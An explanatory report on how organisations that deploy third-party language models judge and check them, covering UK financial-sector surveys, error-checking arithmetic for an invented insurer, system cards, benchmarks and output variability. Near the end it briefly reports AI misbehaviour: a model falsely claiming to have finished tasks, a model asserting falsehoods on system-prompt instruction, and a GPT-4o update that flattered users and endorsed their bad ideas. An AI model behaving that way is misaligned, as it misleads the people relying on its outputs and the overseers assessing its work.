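# What organisations know about the language models they deploy, and how they check the outputs

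## Who deploys language models, and what is there to understand and check?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, following patterns in a very large body of writing. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the leading models. Far more organisations use them to draft letters, summarise files, write software or answer customers, and most of those organisations had no part in building the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whoever built it. A provider is a company that develops a model and supplies it to others. The EU's AI Act uses these terms in much the same way.

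A deployer has to decide how much to rely on text from a language model that someone else built and that sometimes makes mistakes. This decision depends on what the deployer knows about the model and how much of the output a person or another program checks.

Estimates of how many businesses use language models, or AI of any kind, vary by survey. The British statistics office, the ONS, found that 18% of businesses with 10 or more employees used large language models in June 2026. UKTN's *UK businesses use AI to support staff not replace them* (2026), also using ONS data, reports that 35% of such firms used AI of any kind, up from about 12% in late 2023. The ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, which have a great deal of correspondence to automate. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey by the UK's technology department, found that only 16% of businesses used any AI in early 2025,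 but it included the smallest firms. Of the firms using AI, 85% used it for language and text, which the department thinks is probably because ready-made tools are easy to get. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report*, the interviewers spoke to whoever oversaw technology at each of 3,500 businesses, so the survey doesn't cover staff who use a chatbot without telling their employer.

In 2025, 20% of EU firms with 10 or more employees used AI, most commonly to analyse written language, according to official figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 53% of the EU firms that used AI bought ready-to-use commercial systems. The share is probably higher for language models, since most firms couldn't afford to train a large one.

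### The chain from provider to customer

Other firms often stand between the provider and the person who reads the output. A provider trains a model, and a software vendor builds it into a product, such as a claims system or a help desk. A deployer buys the product and uses it, and an employee or customer of the deployer receives the output. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the same chain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, but they call the vendor the "deployer" and the deployer the "user".

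Sometimes the chain is shorter, as when the US insurer Travelers built a telephone assistant directly on OpenAI's models. The assistant talks customers through reporting damage to a car. OpenAI (2026) describes it as fully autonomous and reports that 85–90% of those who use it finish filing their claim that way. This figure comes from the provider's publicity and does not measure how many of the claims contained mistakes.

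The provider, vendor and deployer each know different things about the model, while the customer sees only the letter they receive. The provider knows the model's limits and the failures found in testing, but not how a particular insurer will use it. The vendor customises the model, and Reed and colleagues note that firms in this position are often smaller and less technically able than the provider. The deployer best understands the job and the consequences of a mistake, but may never hear of weaknesses that the provider or vendor found.

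Reed and colleagues suggest that this knowledge fails to reach deployers because of commercial confidentiality, and because some firms don't notice the risks they have created. Other risks arise only when components from different firms are combined, so they stay hidden until the deployer switches the system on. Microsoft funded this research, but its conclusion that regulation should reach further up the supply chain does not favour Microsoft.

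A deployer may not see all the instructions its model receives. A system prompt is standing text that goes to the model with the user's message and takes priority over it. The provider writes one, and vendors and deployers can add their own. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) observe that most parties see only their own addition, and that end users usually see none of the text the others wrote. They gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models' descriptions of people showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt. A vendor may therefore change what a deployer's customers receive by adding a line the deployer cannot read.

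*AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that firms that build on another firm's model cannot probe it as they would their own, so they have to rely on explanations from further up the supply chain to explain a result. Switching models can also be costly if an application depends on one model's quirks, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes, and providers add to the cost by bundling their models with other tools.

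### Why a fluent answer can be false

The first and longest stage of training adjusts a language model to predict the next word in real text. This makes the output grammatical and suitable in tone, because grammar and tone follow patterns that recur millions of times. But many facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, but a sentence that begins "She was born on" normally continues with a date, so the model produces one. If the date is wrong, it is an example of what researchers call a hallucination, a confident and plausible falsehood.

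Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the point mathematically. They start from a job that looks easier than writing: sorting finished statements into valid and invalid, where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job after a fashion. It assigns each statement a probability, and one can count the statement as valid if the probability exceeds a set threshold. The proof then runs from sorting back to writing:

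rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The exact version subtracts two correction terms, which are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and few right ones. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a model sorts them badly, so it must also make errors when it writes. In one simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training data contain no errors.

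That result applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Later stages remove many of the errors. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, attribute the remaining errors to the way the field scores its tests. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers will outscore one that sometimes declines. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

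*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two rival explanations alongside this one. One is a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. The other is the finding that people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. The three explanations differ on what better training could achieve, but none gives a deployer reason to assume that its current model is free of errors.

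Readers are a weak safeguard because they tend to trust text that reads well. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite earlier research in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, regardless of accuracy. In their own survey, mostly of people in Germany and Switzerland, 68% of users said they had encountered hallucinations and 14% were unsure. Users who do not check answers cannot be sure whether they have encountered any.

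### Knowing the workings and knowing the behaviour

Understanding how a model works is quite different from understanding how it behaves. The first means knowing what happens inside the model and why a particular input led to a particular output. A deployer who understands the model's behaviour knows what it produces on the deployer's own tasks: which errors are typical, how often they occur, how much the answer varies when a question is repeated, which jobs to keep away from the model, and what changed after the provider's last update.

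A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Deployers know almost nothing about how a model works, and they cannot find out by asking it. Reed and colleagues warn that a model will give a plausible account of its own reasoning that may not be true. But anyone can observe a model's behaviour from outside, just as doctors could observe aspirin's effects and prescribed it for decades before anyone could explain how it worked.

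iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division* has a small example. The Australian insurer Hollard tried out a system that condenses dozens of pages of claim notes into a paragraph. In testing, its staff found no invented content, but they did find that the summaries failed to pick up customers' feelings, and so in some cases missed signs that a customer might be vulnerable. Nobody needed to see inside the model to learn this, and a claims department is much better placed to notice it than a provider. The account comes from a Hollard manager speaking at a software supplier's event, with no count of the summaries that staff had examined.

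In an invented example, an insurer uses a third-party model to draft 10,000 claim replies a month. Of these, 3%, or 300 letters, contain a material error, meaning a mistake that would change what the customer receives, does or believes about the claim. The letter might state the wrong excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays), give a wrong deadline, or refuse cover that the policy grants. The insurer does not know this error rate. If its staff try the system on 20 letters before launch, there is a 54% chance that they will see no material error. With 100 letters, the chance is still about 5%.

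Published test scores are no substitute for such trials, because an error rate depends on the task as much as on the model. Four of the models that *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) covered in June 2026 made none of the errors it counted on Japanese-language questions about stroke care. The best model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* answers 67% of its 6,000 factual questions correctly. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that when five models recommended software packages, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024, so a newer model does not necessarily make fewer errors on a given task.

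The labels on such scores can also mislead. Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model that declined every question would get the best possible score, zero. A deployer that read the rate as the share of all outputs that are false would badly misjudge the model.

### Four ways of checking an output

Even an insurer that knows its model's typical errors still has to find the particular letters that contain them.

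A person can read each letter before it goes out, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. In Mint's 2023 report *Companies Want Workers to Trust AI—But Not Completely*, Rosalia Tungaraza of the health system Baptist Health trusted doctors to check AI summaries of their own consultations because their careers were at stake. She was less confident about call centres, and worried about what staff do once the tool has worked five times in a row.

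The insurer can instead closely check a random sample of letters each month, perhaps after sending them. Most letters then go out unread, but the insurer learns roughly how often the model makes mistakes.

Automated checks can cover every output. A simple rule can compare the excess in the letter with the excess in the policy record, or a second language model can grade the draft. Kalai and colleagues tested a check in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system gives no answer. This reduced errors for all four models tested, but it also discarded some correct answers, as any check with false alarms will.

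Finally, the insurer can wait for complaints and correct the errors customers report. This is cheap, but it relies on customers, who have the least information. A customer who reads that the policy does not cover a burst pipe may believe it, and one who is overpaid is unlikely to report it. Some errors lead to lawsuits rather than complaints. Mondaq's *AI In Insurance Claims And Legal Practice* warns that an insurer that wrongly denies a claim on an AI tool's recommendation may face litigation for bad faith.

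### Coverage and detection rate

Two numbers describe how much a check achieves. Coverage is the share of outputs that somebody or something checks at all. Detection rate is the share of the errors in those checked outputs that the check finds. Provided that the choice of letters to check has nothing to do with which letters are wrong,

errors caught = errors × coverage × detection rate

For the invented insurer, with its 300 bad letters a month and some equally invented detection rates, the arithmetic gives:

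| Check before sending | Coverage | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read every letter closely | 100% | 80% | 240 | 60 |
| Staff skim every letter | 100% | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| Staff study a random tenth | 10% | 90% | 27 | 273 |
| None | 0% | n/a | 0 | 300 |

A poor check lets errors through and also gives the insurer a false picture of how the model behaves. Checking a random tenth of the letters stops the fewest errors of the three checks, but it gives a better estimate of the error rate than skimming does. Staff who find 27 errors in 1,000 letters will put the rate at 2.7%, which is close to the truth. Staff who skim all 10,000 and find 60 will put it at 0.6%, and may well conclude that the model is good enough for them to stop reading.

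A firm that uses a language model to check every output can truthfully claim full coverage and still miss most errors. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), three small language models graded almost 100,000 pieces of code, each containing a convincing planted error. On average, 78% of the models missed a given error, and 93% did when the error involved importing a made-up software package. The researchers wanted errors that were hard to spot, so the models would probably catch a larger share in ordinary work.

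The insurer could truthfully answer yes to the survey question "Do you review outputs?" under all three checks in the table, although the number of bad letters that reach customers ranges from 60 to 273. The question measures coverage, and only roughly, because surveys tend to count people or firms rather than outputs. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on language model outputs without verifying their accuracy, and an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. A worker who verifies outputs may check one in ten or all of them, and may find most of the errors or hardly any.

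Even when a company says that staff review everything, it can be unclear what the review involves. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI to make insurance policy* (Kell, 2025) reports that the US insurer applied generative AI to the 50,000 messages it sends customers each day. Its chief information officer told the Wall Street Journal that claims agents no longer wrote the emails, but that the agent "still looks at them just to make sure they're accurate". According to *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec* (Tangermann), a spokesperson then disputed this and insisted that employees draft every email themselves and may use AI to make it clearer. Under either account, Allstate could tell a survey that a person reviews every message, but neither account includes how long the agents look or how many of the wrong emails they catch.

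## How well do deployers say they understand the models they use?

The ONS leaves finance and insurance out of its figures on AI use, but the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise Britain's financial firms, have run their own survey four times since 2019. In 2024 they asked firms whether they used AI and how well they understood the AI they used.

### The 2024 survey

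According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a "complete understanding". The question covered all the AI technologies a firm used, whether developed in-house or bought from a supplier.

The survey received responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The percentages leave out firms with no plans to use AI in the next three years, so they describe about 100 firms. Roughly 46 of these chose "partial" and 34 chose "complete", and the Bank gives no figure for the other 20. About 12 of the 100 had not started using AI and were presumably describing technology they only planned to use. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* wrongly gives the 46% as a share of the firms already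 using AI.

The sample is also too small to show that "partial" is a more common answer than "complete" across the industry. If the two were equally common, a random sample of 80 firms would show a gap at least this large about one time in five.

The Bank attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models, which firms said they understood less fully than their own. A third of the AI uses that firms reported were third-party, up from 17% in 2022. The share reached 65% in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance. An insurer might buy its recruitment software and build its own pricing model, but it would have to give a single answer about how well it understood both. The Bank published no separate percentages for bought and in-house systems that year, so its explanation rests on what firms told it. A shortage of skills may be another reason, since 81% of firms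 said it held back their use of AI to some extent, and a quarter called it a large constraint.

Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up only 17% of the AI uses in the 2024 survey. The most common type, at 32%, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A bank that builds such a model to score loan applications has chosen the inputs and holds the data used to train it.

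The bank can also use an explainability method to work out why an applicant got a particular score. Of the firms using AI, 81% used at least one such method. A popular one, Shapley values, measures how much each input contributed to the score. Suppose a model scores an applicant 50 with no information, 70 with income alone, 40 with debts alone and 65 with both. Income adds 20 points on its own and 25 on top of the debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5.

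An analyst can apply similar methods to a language model and estimate which words in a claim file most affected the draft letter. That estimate would not show whether the policy covers a burst pipe. The firms that claimed complete understanding were probably thinking mainly of models like the loan scorer, and fewer would probably have claimed it for language models alone.

### What changed in 2026

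The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that answered the full survey, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Participation was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Firms that use a lot of AI and have staff to answer questions about it were probably keener to respond than firms that use none, so the results may well overstate how much AI the industry uses.

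*Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, gives the main figures on understanding and third-party systems. In the table, "high-materiality" describes AI that the surveyed firms rated as having a large impact, for example because it affects many customers or the firm's solvency.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
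| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI that was a foundation model (2024) or generative (2026) | 17% | 56% |
| Third-party share of all AI | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI | about 33% | 53% |
| Understanding | 46% partial, 34% complete | 77% relied on deep technical understanding for in-house systems, 24% for third-party systems |

The "about 33%" is a calculation. In 2024 firms rated 16% of their third-party AI and 16% of their AI overall as high-materiality, so third-party AI must have made up about the same share of their high-materiality AI as of all their AI.

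Legal 500 warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, but only 57% of the group that includes payment companies and exchanges did. If more insurers and fewer exchanges responded to the next survey, the overall share of firms using AI would rise even if no firm had changed its own use.

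A few large firms also have a large effect on any figure based on the number of systems. In 2026, ten respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin. The rise in the third-party share of high-materiality AI could therefore come mostly from purchases by a few companies, and a typical building society may have bought nothing new.

The figures on understanding are the hardest to compare because the 2024 figures cover how much firms said they understood, while the 2026 figures cover whether they relied on their own deep technical understanding or on a supplier's assurances and contractual protections. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, reports that 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances for third-party systems. Since this and the 24% relying on their own understanding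 add up to more than 100%, some firms must have given both answers.

Neither Lewis Silkin nor 凤凰网 gives a new figure for partial or complete understanding. The 24% and the 34% from 2024 come from different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that understanding fell. A firm could learn a bought model's usual mistakes well through months of testing and still not claim a deep technical understanding of it.

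Comparing the 77% with the 24% is fair, though, because both come from the same survey. The gap is far too wide for a small sample to explain, and it supports the Bank's 2024 view that firms understand the models they buy less well than the ones they build.

Even the 77% may be too high. In 2024 the Bank counted AI as third-party only if an outside firm had done most of the work of developing or deploying it. If the same definition applied in 2026, an insurer that built its own claims assistant around a model from OpenAI could have called the assistant in-house. Some firms probably did something like this. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems and third-party systems only 39%, so at least 17% of all systems were both generative and in-house. Few of these firms will have trained a large language model themselves. Their engineers may well understand the software around the model deeply,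 but they probably know little more about the model itself than the provider's other customers do.

Firms also rely on assurances from a small number of suppliers. The three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54% of firms' reported relationships with such providers, according to Lewis Silkin. If one of them wrongly describes how its model behaves, it could mislead many banks and insurers at once.

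### Understanding the workings or the behaviour

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. Validation has traditionally emphasised how a model turns inputs into outputs, which "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. Several participants wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and setting limits on what a system's outputs can lead to.

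Firms that want to deploy more AI have a good case for being required to measure a model's errors, which they can start doing now, rather than explain each output, though they also have an interest in a requirement they can meet. Even the providers can't fully explain why their models produce a particular output, so a bank that waited until it could trace every step would never use a language model.

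This disagreement about what to look for makes the 2024 answers hard to interpret. A risk manager who thinks understanding a model means tracing how it works would have to answer "partial" about any language model, no matter how many outputs the firm had tested. A claims manager who thinks it means knowing which letters to double-check could answer "complete" after a good trial. Both answers would be reasonable, because the Bank's report does not define either word.

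### How far to trust a firm's rating of itself

The risk manager and the claims manager could even work for the same firm, but the survey records only one answer per firm. In 2024 the median large UK bank reported 39 uses of AI, and the median large international bank reported 49. Whoever filled in the form had to sum up in a word or two what hundreds of colleagues knew about dozens of systems, some of which that person had probably never used.

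Surveys differ even on whether firms use AI, a much simpler question than how well they understand it. The ONS cites an estimate that 71% of UK firms use at least one AI technology, compared with 35% in its own series. It attributes part of such differences to measurement, since estimates tend to be higher when they take a broad view of the whole firm and lower when they capture direct use by workers or particular departments. Surveys about understanding can have the same problem, and people may also disagree about what "understanding" means.

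Some models may be missing from the answers. A software supplier can add a language model to a product that a firm already uses, and if the firm doesn't know about the model, it can't rate how well it understands it. Respondents to the 2024 survey seem to have been aware of this, because embedded or "hidden" models were among the risks they expected to grow most over the next three years.

Confidence can also rise without much new knowledge. ITPro's *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race* reports on a survey of 1,000 senior UK decision-makers that the polling company Censuswide carried out for Microsoft in January 2026. In it, 90% were confident that their firm could properly assess the business value of its AI, up from 49% in 2025 and 33% in 2023. Firms may have improved at this, but 41 percentage points is a large gain for one year. About a quarter of the leaders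 also said that their staff training would fall short of what they needed to make the best use of AI. Microsoft sells AI and benefits if customers seem sure of what they are getting.

An organisation can also measure a model's business value without knowing how the model behaves. The invented insurer could time its staff and know to the minute how much time the drafts save, but not know how many of the letters contain a material error. It would then overestimate the drafts' value, because it would leave out the cost of correcting those errors.

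Firms that answered "partial" in the 2024 survey may be better informed than those that answered "complete", although headlines took "partial" as a bad sign. Suppose two insurers use the same model for the same letters, with the same 3% error rate. Northern Mutual checks 20 letters before launch and finds no errors, which can easily happen with so few. It has no reason to doubt that it understands the model. Southern Mutual checks 500 and finds about 15 errors, a few of them in a type of claim where nobody had expected any. Southern now knows roughly how often the model fails, and that there are probably kinds of failure it hasn't seen yet, so it would be the one to answer "partial" if the Bank asked them both.

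If there were many firms like these, "partial" would be a more common answer among firms that had tested their models thoroughly. The Bank did not publish the answers in a form that would show whether it was. The 2026 figures suggest that self-ratings have some basis in fact, because firms claimed deep understanding far more often for systems they had built, where they have the code and usually the data, than for systems they had bought. So a firm's rating probably reflects how much information it has on a model's workings more than how well it knows the model's behaviour, which depends on testing.

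Better survey design would help a little. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,503 UK businesses of all kinds, used cognitive testing, which means trying out questions on people to see how they interpret them, and longer follow-up interviews with 50 of the businesses. The same methods could show what a bank means by "partial", although the bank would still be assessing its own understanding.

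Factual questions would make it harder for a firm to rely on confidence. Survey researchers could ask how often the model makes a material error in the firm's main use of it, how many outputs staff examined to find out, and what they retested after the provider last changed the model. Southern Mutual could report an error rate of about 3%, based on 500 letters. Northern Mutual would have to report that it had examined only 20 letters and found no errors.

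## Why is it hard for a deployer to know how a model will behave?

A deployer that wanted to report its model's error rate would probably look first at what the provider has published. The main document is the system card, which describes how the provider tested a new model and what it found.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers biological weapons and other catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, agent safety, unintended behaviour, and the model's welfare and capabilities. Much of this is more useful to a government than to an insurer that wants to know whether the model's letters will be correct.

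Some of the findings do matter to the insurer. Anthropic found the new model less likely than earlier ones to make up the contents of its inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But when answering factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to say something false, if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless.

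None of this gives the insurer an error rate for its letters, because answering from memory is a different task from drafting a reply from a claim file and a policy document. On languages, Anthropic writes that "output quality varies by language" and reports results on two sets of exam-style questions. An insurer in Warsaw couldn't tell from a good result on those questions whether the model explains an excess correctly in Polish.

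The deployer may also get a different version of the model from the one that was tested. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use directly, while most customers get Fable. Fable's extra filters block some harmless requests, so an insurer that handles claims for hacking damage might get refusals that a car insurer would not. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better when it was given the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot. A company that builds its own product on the model has to write its own instructions.

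Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so deployers mostly have to trust its results. But even an honest and complete system card would leave out the figure the insurer most needs, the rate of material errors in its own letters for each type of claim, when the model works in the insurer's language and with its policy documents and instructions.

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much providers reveal. Their latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled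 the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon scored 39 and finished in the middle, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The average in 2024 was 58, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) takes the drop as a sign that companies disclose less overall. The drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution for the same reason. Some companies clearly did become less open, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its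 training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%.

A deployer shouldn't choose a model by its provider's total score. Companies earn points for publishing their energy use and their organisation chart, neither of which helps to predict a wrong deadline in a letter. A few indicators are closer to what a deployer needs:

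| What the company publishes | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat those tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Measurements of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for this pattern. Good capability results help to sell a model, while a published list of its risks could help someone sue the company. Business customers seem to encourage disclosure, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. One company nevertheless declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that focus on business customers.

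The index counts only public information. A large bank may be able to get more from a provider privately, though a small building society probably can't. Providers also lack information. IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, reported that they did not know how heavily their business customers used their models, or for what purposes.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Nearly every provider publishes results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A model's error rate on a benchmark can differ from its error rate in a claims department even if nobody has cheated or made a mistake.

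The simplest reason is that the mix of cases differs. Suppose a model gets 1% of simple claims wrong and 10% of complicated ones. On a benchmark with nine simple claims for every complicated one, its error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If half of an insurer's claims are complicated, the same model will get 5.5% of its letters wrong. The insurer could correct for this if the benchmark had separate results for each type of claim, but a general benchmark is unlikely to include the insurer's types of claim.

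The model may also have trained on a benchmark's questions, which would help it do better on them than on new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has an example. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It then corrected this to say that the training had included the public test puzzles too, and replaced a chart of scores on those puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the mistake, since no company in the transparency index adequately discloses this kind of overlap.

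Benchmark questions also tend to include all the information the model needs. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to 1,298 people in the UK, who had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

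When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than participants who didn't use them. Some participants left out important details, and others didn't follow up on a correct suggestion. The researchers also tested the models with exam questions and simulated patients, but neither test predicted how badly the real conversations would go.

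The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a claims handler does the same job every day and would probably learn what to type. But a handler in a hurry might still leave out the customer's second policy, and a benchmark that always supplies both policies would not test how the model responds to that omission.

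### The same question, different answers

The insurer could avoid these problems by testing the model on its own claims, but the model's letters about the same claim would still vary from one attempt to the next.

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. Suppose a model drafting a letter has reached "Your excess is £", and it gives 250 a probability of 90%, 500 a probability of 8%, and 100 a probability of 2%. If the correct excess is £250, about one letter in ten will state the wrong figure.

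A setting called temperature controls how much the software favours likely pieces of text:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/temperature)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The chance of £250 rises to about 99.2%, and the chance of £500 falls to about 0.8%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely piece. This makes the letters more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the model had given £500 the highest probability, every letter would state the wrong excess. For some models, the provider does not let customers change the temperature.

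Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces of text (tokens). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

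The cause was rounding. A computer that keeps only four digits would work out 1,000 + 0.4 as 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round up to 1,001. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. This occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, so a customer's letter can depend slightly on how busy the server is. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations to keep the order the same, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, although the model ran more slowly.

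The experiment used one model and one question, and the reported differences between answers were harmless because Queens is part of New York City. It shows that answers vary more than a deployer might expect, but not how often the variation turns a right answer into a wrong one.

A test that drafts each letter once can show an insurer how often a model makes errors, but not whether it would repeat them on the same claims. Suppose 3% of the letters contain a material error. The model may get the same 3% of claims wrong every time, perhaps because those customers hold two policies, or it may have a 3% chance of getting any claim wrong. If it drafted each letter ten times, it would fail repeatedly on the same few claims in the first case, and at least once on about 26% of all claims in the second. The insurer could send the difficult claims to a person in the first case, but in the second there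 would be no particular type of claim to send.

Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of their questions, such as spacing and punctuation, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of one small 2023 model. Hua and colleagues later argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this apparent sensitivity came from strict marking schemes, which rejected right answers that were phrased in unexpected ways. When they used a language model to mark the answers instead, the scores varied much less between wordings.

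So a stray comma probably matters less than the older result suggests to a deployer whose staff read the answers. But Help Net Security notes that outputs may still vary with context, phrasing and conversation history, which makes failures harder to reproduce. If a customer complains about a wrong deadline and the insurer's staff run the claim again, they may well get a correct letter and conclude that the customer misread the first one.

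### When the model changes

An insurer that has tested a model on 500 letters, some of them several times, knows a good deal about how the model behaves. But if the provider then updates the model, the insurer can't be sure how much of that knowledge still applies.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's behaviour can change between versions. It compared how the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%.

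In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. They noted that the June version often put formatting marks around its code, and that the researchers had counted this as a failure even when the code was correct. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. GPT-4's score on that test had fallen from 98% to 2%. The less dramatic figures come from a later version of the study, which also tested numbers that were not prime.

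The criticism is right about capability, but the change could still cause problems. If a deployer's software ran GPT-4's code automatically, the new formatting marks would have stopped the code from running, however good it was. A person reading the code would hardly have noticed them. So whether an update makes a model worse depends partly on what the deployer does with the output.

Providers can fail to predict how their own updates will change a model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was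 slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. A firm whose staff asked ChatGPT to comment on a business plan that weekend could not have learned of the problem from OpenAI beforehand.

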